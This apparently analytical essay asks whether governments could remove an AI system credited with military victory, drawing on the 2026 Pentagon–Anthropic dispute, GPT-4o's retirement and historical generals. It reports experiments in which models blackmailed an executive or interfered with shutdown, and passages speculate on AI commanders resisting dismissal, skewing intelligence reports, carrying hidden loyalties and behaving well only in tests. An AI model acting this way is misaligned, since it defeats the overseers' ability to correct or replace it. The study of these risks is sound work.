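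*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (Axios, 2026) quoted a senior official in mid-February as saying that the government might end its relationship with Anthropic, but would need "an orderly replacement". On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either declare Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain or invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat its services as essential and compel the company to provide them. These threats contradict each other, but they make more sense if Hegseth wanted to be rid of a difficult supplier and was not sure that the Pentagon could do without its product.

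### The order, and who obeyed it

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but allowed six months for agencies such as the Pentagon that already relied on it. He threatened the company with criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during that time. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and that Anthropic would have to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

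Civilian agencies obeyed quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything "ASAP". However, the radio station WDEZ reported that one agency's chief information officer planned to "slow-roll" the phase-out, assuming the government and Anthropic would reconcile before the deadline. In Feaver's agency theory, this is shirking, which is hard to detect when the official can blame technical difficulties.

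That official had some reason to expect a deal. Hegseth signed the formal finding against Anthropic on 3 March, relying on a memorandum in which Michael called the company "hostile". The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Claude in the war with Iran

Fortune (2026) noted that Trump and Hegseth had announced their measures on the eve of the war. Palantir had built Claude into the Maven Smart System, which American forces used to find and rank targets in Iran. McNamee, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that two sources expected the military to keep using Claude until it had a replacement. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) cites CBS News as reporting that the military used Claude in the war after Trump's order.

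Trump could announce Claude's removal at once and carry it out later, because a six-month grace period let the Pentagon keep using it after he had publicly condemned its maker. A president could hardly give a general six months' notice, since the general might use the time to rally his officers. Lincoln, in a similar difficulty in September 1862, had to give McClellan his army back.

Some of the forces gave up Claude sooner than others. On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic tools in use against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). But three days later, a Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

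Rebuilding everything that people had connected to Claude was harder than replacing the model itself. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models". But developers had made their own agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) to sift through large amounts of data, and they were frustrated at the prospect of losing them. Estimates of the time needed ranged from a few months to 18 months.

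The chance that the Pentagon would change its mind gave contractors another reason to hesitate. It had told them to report how much they relied on Anthropic and to begin winding down that use. They could switch quickly to OpenAI, Google or xAI, or withdraw in a way that would let them return to Anthropic later. A colonel who expects a dismissed general to come back has the same incentive to stay on good terms with him.

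### Had Maven really moved?

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days, until about the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. Even by Michael's account, the Pentagon narrowly missed that deadline. He told reporters on 10 September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models, that the rest would follow by the end of the month, and that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

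However, the BBC reported in early October that Claude was still in Maven. The two statements could both be true if Michael meant that the main users had switched while some parts of the system still used Claude. He might also have been wrong, or have exaggerated. A court was about to rule on the government's treatment of Anthropic, which gave him a reason to present the change as easy and nearly complete, so it is safer to treat "months ago" as an interested official's claim than as the date of Claude's removal from Maven.

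The same caution applies to Michael's statement that soldiers using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. One official told Vincent that with Claude on a computer at home he could do in 20 minutes what took him four hours on government systems. He attributed the difference to the government platform, which did not let him build agents or connect the AI to his inbox, so his experience is weak evidence of which model is better.

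Michael said the Pentagon's being "solely reliant on one model" would have been a mistake even without the dispute with Anthropic. He argued that the lead in the industry changes every month, perhaps every week, so the military could get stuck with a model that had fallen behind. He wanted several models available at once.

Having several competing models should give a government the freedom that Machiavelli thought Rome gained from its many good generals, but only if its staff can move their work from one model to another. The developers would still have had to rebuild their agents even if they had had a contract with a second supplier.

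### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts in March because Hegseth had used two different laws against it. On 8 April, in the middle of the war, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision while it considered the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) excerpts the order. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with how the military obtained AI during a conflict. The war thus helped the Pentagon defend its decision in court, even though it also made it harder to stop using Claude.

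In the final rulings, Judge Rita Lin in California found for Anthropic on 27 August, but the D.C. Circuit found for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one.

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person", whatever the motive |
| Anthropic's control over Claude | It cannot alter or shut down a deployed model | It shapes the behaviour of each new version |
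| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Lin set the decision aside | The decision stands |

The Pentagon had suggested that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but Lin found no evidence that the company could. Once Anthropic hands over a model, it cannot see what the Pentagon asks the model, change the model or turn it off, and the Pentagon tests each model before using it. Lin's findings suggest that a government could keep running a copy against the maker's wishes, at least for a while.

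The copy would become outdated, though. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), thought the Pentagon could not keep using systems "trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He thought it would need new versions, and Anthropic would decide how those behaved. He pointed out that Anthropic trains its restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. In one case, in 2025, the Centers for Disease Control was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Katsas also took seriously Hegseth's warning about models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*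 (2026) reports.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at subversion and deceit, not at a contractor who openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Neither ruling required the Pentagon to use Claude. Lin wrote that it was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor. Anthropic went to court over the penalties that went beyond losing the Pentagon's business, especially Hegseth's attempt to stop every military contractor from dealing with it, which would have threatened much of its other business. Parliament made a comparable mistake in 1647, when it called soldiers enemies of the state before they had agreed to disband.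 A supplier has much less reason to fight if it expects to lose only a contract than if it expects to lose most of its customers.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and 17 former national security officials, including two former national security advisers, supported the request. By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that day that it would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

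The government did not cut itself off from Anthropic completely, either. In April the company announced a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity, and Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began using it. Ferdinand II also recalled a dismissed commander when he needed him again, but after a longer gap of two years.

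### Who resisted Claude's removal?

Claude helped process intelligence and rank targets but held no authority over forces. The military said humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The government was arguing with a company about what the military could do with a product that, by Hegseth's account, worked very well. It was not trying to take power back from a system that had become too influential.

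All the known resistance to Claude's removal came from people. Anthropic sued, developers complained about losing their tools, and contractors and at least one agency left open the possibility of using Claude again. There is no sign that Claude did anything to stay in place, but this is weak evidence about how an AI commander would behave, because Claude had no command to lose and perhaps no opportunity to interfere with its replacement.

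The case shows that dependence on an AI system can make it hard to remove even when the system doesn't resist. Trump had legal authority over the Pentagon, other suppliers were eager to replace Anthropic, and the company offered to help with the handover. The Pentagon still needed more than six months to remove a system that served as an adviser.

### GPT-4o and the limits of popularity

Claude's defenders mostly had money or work at stake, whereas many of GPT-4o's were fond of the model itself. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and many people came to enjoy its warm, often flattering manner. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Users protested at once, and some described the removal as losing a friend. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed to restore it for paying subscribers. He admitted that the company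 had underestimated how much people valued it and promised plenty of warning before any future withdrawal.

ChatGPT's users quickly got GPT-4o back, while weeks of demonstrations in Ukraine failed to get Fedorov reinstated. Giving way was far easier for OpenAI than it would have been for Zelenskyy. GPT-4o was still available to software developers, OpenAI could restore it without withdrawing GPT-5, and the protesters included customers who could cancel their subscriptions.

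The reprieve lasted six months. In late January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did so despite renewed protests. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates the model's popularity, because only paying subscribers could choose it, and they had to pick it from a menu. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so even 0.1 percent was hundreds of thousands of people, though by then they were a small minority of OpenAI's customers.

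OpenAI had also used the time to make newer models more acceptable by letting users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. It said that complaints about losing GPT-4o had influenced these changes. Zelenskyy tried something similar when he appointed a general who favoured many of Fedorov's reforms. In both cases some people would accept only the original. Lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged users to harm themselves gave OpenAI another reason to retire it.

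Popularity therefore delayed GPT-4o's removal but did not prevent it. Domitian had similarly waited for Agricola's fame to fade. The comparison with a wartime system is limited, because nobody believed that GPT-4o was keeping the country safe, and OpenAI controlled the computers it ran on. Its users could not stop the withdrawal, though they could make it embarrassing and expensive.

### Experiments on models facing replacement

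Neither Claude nor GPT-4o is known to have resisted its withdrawal, but some models have resisted replacement or shutdown in experiments. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested 16 models from several companies. They gave each model an ordinary goal and access to email at an invented firm. The model then learned that an executive planned to replace it, and found information that would embarrass him. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 percent. Telling models not to do such things made the behaviour less common but did not eliminate it.

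In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research used a simpler test. A model working through easy mathematics problems learned that the computer would shut it down before it finished. In an early version, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7. Later tests included newer models such as GPT-5 and Grok 4, and in the worst setup a model interfered 97 percent of the time. The results depended heavily on wording, and models resisted more when the instructions implied that they would never run again.

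In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind examined Palisade's test and concluded that the models were mostly trying to finish their assigned task rather than to survive. When the researchers made it clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, the models they tested stopped interfering. Palisade replied that clearer instructions had not been enough for every model. The distinction may matter less to a government than it seems, since a system determined to finish winning a war could also obstruct its own removal.

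The broader objection is that the scenarios are artificial. The blackmail experiment gave the model a damaging secret just as it learned it would be replaced, and left it few other ways to protect itself. These conditions seldom occur together in real offices, and Lynch and his colleagues knew of no model behaving this way outside a test. We therefore can't use the high rates to estimate how often a model in ordinary use would do this, but they do show that some models could work out a harmful way to avoid replacement, and would use it, without anyone suggesting it.

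Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of runs where it stated that it was being tested. This difference makes it less likely that the model was just playing the part it thought the researchers wanted, and it also makes good behaviour in tests harder to trust.

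That problem affects the encouraging results from newer models. Anthropic reports that none of its models since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has resorted to blackmail in this experiment. Better training probably explains much of this, but the experiment is now famous, and recent models are better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed signs of that recognition inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, it misbehaved somewhat more often, though still less than some earlier models.

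Good results from one company's models do not mean that other companies' models will behave the same way. In early 2026 Palisade put Grok 4 in control of a robot dog and placed a shutdown button in the room. In some trials the model saw a person press the button and changed the robot's software so that it could finish its patrol.

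## Which conditions would hold for an AI credited with winning

No AI has commanded an army, so any comparison between one and a victorious general is an inference from the human cases, from systems that only gave advice, and from staged tests. In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, describes a system that could hold such a command. He expects AI to fully control operations in the decisive early battles of future wars, because he thinks a side that pauses for human decisions will lose. People would still decide whether to start the war, and staff officers would write a "commander's intent", perhaps tens of thousands of pages long, to guide everything the system did after that. Lacey calls it the first and last order the commander would give. The problem of removal would arise if such a system won, the public gave it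 the credit, and the government wanted its authority back.

### Finding a replacement

Lincoln gave McClellan his army back partly because Burnside would not take it, while Truman had Ridgway ready to replace MacArthur. A government removing an AI could replace it with another model or with trained people.

A replacement model should be easier to find than a replacement commander such as Ridgway. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the White House criticizes "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and directs the American armed forces to bring in advanced models from several. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose designing military systems around "replaceability rather than model loyalty". They would convert every model's output to a common format, so that the rest of the command system did not depend on one supplier's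 quirks, and plan a slower way of working for times when no model was available. Their proposal is conceptual, and they report no experiments.

A government could also compare its current commander with a possible replacement better than Lincoln could. In Kedziora and Stone's model, a ruler learns more about his general from a victory but nothing about a successor. A rival AI could go through the records of the same war and show what it would have ordered each day, whereas Lincoln had no way to test how Burnside would have commanded at Antietam. The AI's trial would be imperfect, because the enemy reacted to the first system's orders and might have reacted differently to others.

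People may replace an AI commander less well than they replaced human ones. MacArthur left behind a headquarters full of officers who knew their jobs. An AI commander would probably do much of the staff's work as well, so removing it would mean losing the commander and much of the staff at once.

It is uncertain how much skill officers would have lost by then. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews the best-known field evidence, which comes from medicine. Experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before their hospitals introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4 percent of those they did without it afterwards. But the study was observational, and an earlier randomised trial had found that this type of AI did not improve detection, so it is less obvious why doctors would have come to depend on it. Research on pilots is older and probably more relevant.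 Automation leaves their manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to notice what is going on, diagnose failures and decide what to do next, which is most of what a commander does. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites similar results from a high school, where students did better in practice with generative AI but worse in exams after losing access to it.

If the war lasted only a few months, experienced officers would probably still know how to plan one. The greater danger comes in the following years, as they retire and are succeeded by officers who have never worked without the system. Rival models will probably improve over the same period. A government that waits may therefore find it easier to replace the AI with another one, but harder to go back to human planners.

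### Who takes the orders

An American AI system cannot officially hold command. The White House's memorandum defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals". In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". These rules establish who has authority, but someone else may still control the weapons, as in 1999, when Pakistan's army ignored General Butt, its lawful head.

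If soldiers carry out the system's orders, the government can tell them to stop. However, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that the human check on military AI could shrink to a reflexive click of "accept, accept, accept". Officers who had accepted thousands of good recommendations could still ignore the next one, but they might hesitate out of habit, especially if the system predicted that removing it would be a disaster.

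Removal becomes a different problem if drones and missiles take orders directly from the system. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. As AI takes over their work, fewer people remain whose refusal would matter, until a small group, or one person, could take over a country without persuading anybody. The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of government could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal to him. A developer could build a secret loyalty into AI systems. Or a few insiders could keep for themselves an AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

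*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025) is mainly about people who misuse AI. Applying its argument to an AI that resists its own removal takes only a modest inference. Nearly all of Sulla's senior officers left him in 88 BC, but he could still march on Rome because his soldiers stayed. An AI in direct control of its weapons would need neither officers nor soldiers.

Ferdinand II beat Wallenstein by winning over one garrison after another. Identical software would also rule out this method. If every drone runs the same model and receives the same information, it may be impossible to win them over one group at a time.

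The opposite arrangement, in which forces instantly obey the president, is also dangerous. It would make the AI commander easy to remove, but nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order from the president. An article in Lawfare contrasts "AI henchmen", which are loyal to a person without limit, with systems trained to follow the law. A law-following system might, however, decide that its own dismissal was illegal. One tentative suggestion is to let the system refuse orders to act but never orders to stop. That would preserve something like the disobedience of a Soviet officer who in 1983 declined to treat a false alarm as a missile attack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the question of whether automated forces could leave room for such disobedience. The rule works less well for air defences, because stopping them during an attack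 could kill as many people as firing them by mistake.

### Who could judge its performance

The Joint Chiefs defeated MacArthur's argument because they were professional soldiers of comparable standing. An AI commander would not have peers in the same sense, because expertise might be split between engineers who understand the model and generals who understand the war. A general who criticised the AI might seem to be defending his own job, and a rival company that criticised it would want the contract, much as Konev stood to gain from Zhukov's disgrace.

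The speed of the fighting makes it harder to judge whether an AI deserves credit for winning. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a hearing in Washington that September. If officers cannot check individual targets in time, they will struggle to tell afterwards which of several million decisions won the war, or whether the enemy would have lost anyway.

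Investigators would have better evidence than the senators of 1951, however. Wei and Shu propose that the military log which version of a model it used, what instructions it gave the model, when people intervened and what happened. With those records and a preserved copy of the system, investigators could put it back in the same situation, change one fact and see whether it made the same choice, whereas MacArthur could only testify about his reasons. The plan's weakness, which Wei and Shu call "audit asymmetry", is that a supplier may keep to itself the information needed to explain what its model did.

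Who controls those records may therefore matter more than how many experts a government has. Lawmakers have at least claimed a part in setting the rules. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel approved provisions on both subjects in 2026.

### One body or many copies

MacArthur was in Tokyo while his troops were in Korea, and Zhukov was in Albania when Khrushchev turned the marshals against him. An AI may not be separated from its forces in this way, because it can run in a data centre, a headquarters and ten thousand drones at once. In Lacey's scenario, some of the agents that direct the fighting travel with the swarms in case communications fail. Designers would want this because an enemy will try to cut the links between headquarters and the front. But the same design may let the forces keep fighting after their own government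 cuts those links to stop them.

One possible remedy is to give the system authority that expires unless people renew it. Each drone could need a new code from a human office every few days and land if none arrived. A Roman dictator's six-month term worked in a similar way. An enemy who jammed the codes could ground the whole force. A longer period between codes would reduce that risk but give the government less protection against the system itself.

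The government would probably also have to control the off switch. The White House's memorandum says that no company may be able to disable or secretly alter a system on which American forces depend. This protects those forces from a supplier that changes its mind during a battle, but it also means the supplier could not help shut down a system that had stopped obeying. The *Washington Examiner* opinion piece *Silicon Valley can't own the Pentagon's kill switch* argues that the government should have the technical means to stop a system, freeze an approved version or return to an earlier one.

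Once the government controls the machines, an AI is much easier to replace than a general in one respect, because installing a new model in a drone leaves no loyalty to the old one. When McClellan was removed, his friends stayed in the army and undermined Burnside for weeks.

### What could replace a pension

Generals give up command more readily when they expect to live comfortably afterwards. The nearest existing equivalent for an AI is a promise to preserve it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews a model about its retirement and records its preferences, but does not promise to act on them. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that this model, which Anthropic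 retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process.

Anthropic gives safety as one of its reasons for promising to preserve model weights. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means and misbehaved when it had no other option, so a harmless option might prevent some resistance. Meditations on Digital Minds' *Model weight preservation* describes the promise as a good precedent but argues that the case for its direct benefits is weaker than it first appears.

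Whether the promise would work on an AI commander depends on what the AI wants. If it wants to keep existing, it might value being stored. If it mainly wants to complete its mission, as the researchers who re-examined Palisade's shutdown tests thought those models did, it would care more about whether its successor would continue the mission. Nobody can design an exit for it without knowing which it wants. In the worked example with invented payoffs, a secure retirement strongly discouraged a general from revolting, but nobody could say what payoff to enter for an AI's retirement.

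Storing an AI's weights also creates a risk that a general's pension does not. The mathematician Haggstrom argues in *On model weight preservation* that keeping the weights of a sufficiently dangerous system might be reckless, because somebody could steal them or the AI could smuggle them out. He concludes that Anthropic should then break its promise to keep them. He may be right, but that makes the promise least believable to the most dangerous systems, which are the ones that most need to believe it. Wallenstein had the same commitment problem with Ferdinand. An outside body could hold an encrypted copy while the government held the key, but the government would still have to persuade the system that it would one day use the key, which is not much easier than making the original promise believable.

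The people around the system also need an exit, and theirs is easier to arrange than the system's. Officers want new posts, and the company wants to get other contracts and avoid being blacklisted, as Anthropic did.

### Credit and campaigners

If an AI were credited with winning a war, people would claim some of that credit too: the president for choosing to trust it, the generals for writing its instructions, and the company for building it. Lacey has already divided up some of the credit for the American campaign in Iran, writing that Maven made targeting five times faster and that adding Claude brought another tenfold increase. If the public gives most of the credit to people, the government may be able to retire the system with little fuss.

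Public opinion is less favourable to AI commanders than to AI in general. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026, just before the war with Iran, about six military uses of AI that varied in lethality and human control. Support fell as automation increased, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. A leader who wanted to return decisions about killing to people would therefore have an argument that many voters already accept.

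Victory might change people's minds about military AI. The best predictor of support across the six uses was whether respondents thought AI was beneficial in general, and a system that had just saved the country would be a powerful example of a benefit. Respondents who saw more risks in AI were also more supportive. The researchers had not expected this, and suggest that some people may regard military AI as dangerous but necessary. Such people might keep supporting the system even if a leader told them it was risky, because they already believed that when they supported it.

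The greatest political difficulty in removing the system may come from what replaces it. If a government replaced machines with soldiers, it might have to recruit or conscript them, and every family with a son or daughter of the right age would have a reason to object. Truman's dismissal of MacArthur didn't require anyone to join the army. Part of Fedorov's appeal in Ukraine came from his promise that drones would end conscription. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes hypothetical leaders who want to reverse automated defence policies but would look weak to their constituents if they did.

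The system would also have organisations defending it. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon is already preparing a command for autonomous warfare. A critic quoted by Common Dreams predicted that a similar proposed command "would act as a sales team" for robotics and autonomous systems. The idea that such a command would defend a particular AI after a war is an inference, but military organisations seldom choose to shrink. However, the AI could not run for president, as McClellan did in 1864, so its supporters would have to find a human candidate who promised to bring it back.

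### Does peace help?

Peace makes it safer to remove a commander, because the enemy can no longer exploit the confusion. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, peace can also give the commander less reason to stay loyal, so a patient ruler waits until the commander's soldiers have gone home.

Demobilisation weakened victorious generals, but an AI commander's drones would not go home after a war. They need no wages and may cost little to keep charged in a warehouse, so the AI would keep its strength unless the government deliberately disarmed the force. The government might be reluctant to do that if a rival country had a similar system. Lacey thinks the first battles of the next war could be over before a president could decide anything. A country that believed this would never feel safe leaving a gap between one AI commander and the next, so it would need to run both together until the successor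 was ready, which would give the old system plenty of warning that it was being replaced.

For an AI that does not resist, peace is clearly the better time for removal. For one that might, the better time depends on whether an enemy restrains it. An enemy restrains a general because he fears that a coup will weaken the country and that he will lose what he has. An AI might have a similar reason for restraint, since a foreign army could destroy its data centres, but it might also have no stake in the state's survival. If it has none, the government could be waiting for a change in risk that never comes.

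### The optimistic case

Unlike a general, an AI has no commission, pension, friends in parliament or right to a trial, and under current American rules it cannot be part of the chain of command. Truman spent five days making sure his advisers agreed before he dismissed MacArthur. A government retiring an AI would not have to accuse it of anything or explain the decision to a court, unless the company sued.

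An AI also need not be ambitious. Governments can often reasonably assume, as a precaution, that a general would like to rule, because generals compete for decades to reach high command and have pride, families and enemies. None of this automatically applies to software. Developers can try to train a system to be indifferent to its replacement, and if they succeed, its ability becomes much less threatening. Winning would not make such a system more ambitious, and it would not resent an ungrateful government. Its weapons are not owed wages or at risk of prosecution, so they lack the shared grievance that drove the New Model Army's mutiny and probably most others.

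The best argument on this side is that engineers can test how an AI responds to dismissal. No president could find out how MacArthur would take his dismissal without dismissing him. Engineers can copy an AI and dismiss the copies thousands of times, in wartime and in peace, with polite and insulting orders. They can also look inside the model for signs that it is hiding something. The armed forces can rehearse with the real system by switching it off for a day each month and leaving officers in charge. This would keep the officers in practice and show whether the switch worked. If the system failed any of these tests, the government could refuse to deploy it while it still had no victory to its credit.

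Officials would have to do the tests properly. The White House's memorandum requires testing, but it also calls for putting AI into service quickly and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how he would reduce the risks if the update shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. This problem comes from governments hurrying, and they could choose to move more slowly.

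### The pessimistic case

A misaligned system, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, could pass all these tests and still resist a real dismissal. If it wanted to keep its command and understood that misbehaving in a test would lead to its removal, it would behave well until it faced a dismissal it believed was real. Good behaviour in tests is therefore reassuring only if the system cannot tell a test from a real dismissal. In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 misbehaved far more often when it stated that the situation was real. A person could also exploit this gap between behaviour in tests and behaviour in real use. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe military robots with a hidden loyalty that pass security checks and join a coup after deployment.

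The monthly rehearsals would help, because the system would actually be switched off. But it might accept a shutdown that it expected to last a day and still resist a permanent one. Human commanders learned to recognise signs that they were about to be removed, and an AI might recognise similar signs in a cancelled maintenance contract or a sudden interest in its records.

Such a system might not need to resist openly. Leaders rely on reports about the enemy, the army and possible successors to decide whether they can spare a commander, and a wartime AI could be writing those reports. An article from the Institute for National Strategic Studies describes how AI can filter information and arrange options to limit an adversary's choices. Nobody has shown a military AI doing this to its own government, but the same methods could work there. The system could give slightly more weight to signs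 of an enemy attack, or find more faults in the rival model than in itself. A president who read such reports would sincerely conclude that this was a bad time for a change. Ludendorff got a similar result by threatening to resign, but the Kaiser knew he was under pressure.

An AI could also defeat the secrecy that Ferdinand and Khrushchev depended on. If it sorted the army's messages and scheduled its meetings, ministers who wanted to discuss removing it would have to talk in person and keep the plan on paper. A few people could do that, but it would be difficult with the hundreds of technicians and officers they would need.

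Punishment would not necessarily deter it either. As the Lawfare article points out, AI agents have no innate fear of punishment. A general is careful because he expects to die if his coup fails, but a system that expects deletion whether it resists or complies has nothing further to lose by resisting.

Both cases seem sound given their assumptions. They differ most on whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in a real removal, and nobody can yet answer that for a system capable of running a war. They overlap more than they appear to on what a government should do in the meantime. An independent intelligence service, a second model and officers who can plan for themselves would be useful even if the optimists were right. Without them, the government would have to trust the system's own account of whether it could be replaced.

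### One dismissal, two armies

Much depends on who controls the forces. In a hypothetical case, a country has won a year-long war with forty drone brigades, all directed by one AI system, and most voters credit the system with the victory. Six weeks after the armistice, the president orders it to hand over command to a general, whose staff will plan with a rival company's model.

In one version, an officer commands each brigade. The system sends him plans, and his staff hold the keys needed to fly the drones. In the other, which is otherwise identical, copies of the system control the drones directly.

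Suppose each officer has a 10 percent chance of siding with the system against the president, independently of the other officers, and the system has a 10 percent chance of refusing.

| | Officers control the brigades | The system controls the brigades |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Forty commanders | The system |
| If they all comply | Days of confusion and slower planning | A handover within minutes |
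| Chance that at least one brigade refuses | 99% | 10% |
| Chance that half or more refuse | Less than one in a billion | 10% |

With human officers, the president will almost certainly meet some resistance and will almost certainly win. On average, four of the 40 brigades will refuse, and the other 36 can surround them. With the system in control, he will probably meet no resistance. But if the system refuses, he loses all 40 brigades and has to rely on the police, the power company and whatever else it does not run. It could resist without attacking anyone, by keeping the drones in the air, announcing that the handover was unsafe and letting its admirers put pressure on him.

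The one-in-a-billion figure is too favorable to people, because real officers watch each other and do not decide independently. If the first few join the system, others may follow. Still, the president would have time to telephone them and could offer each something different.

He could reduce the danger in the second version by giving ten brigades to each of four different models. If each model still has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance of losing at least half the force falls from 10 to about 5 percent, but the chance that at least one model refuses rises to 34 percent. De Bruin found a similar trade-off with rival human forces. The benefit would be smaller if the four companies had trained their models similarly, since the models might refuse for the same reason. Having humans hold the keys would protect him better, though his forces might react more slowly in the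 next war.

The example leaves out what happens after a successful handover. If officers hold the keys, they can also refuse the president if he orders the brigades to arrest his opponents. If the drones obey whoever controls the new model, removing the AI commander leaves the president with forty brigades that will follow any order he gives.
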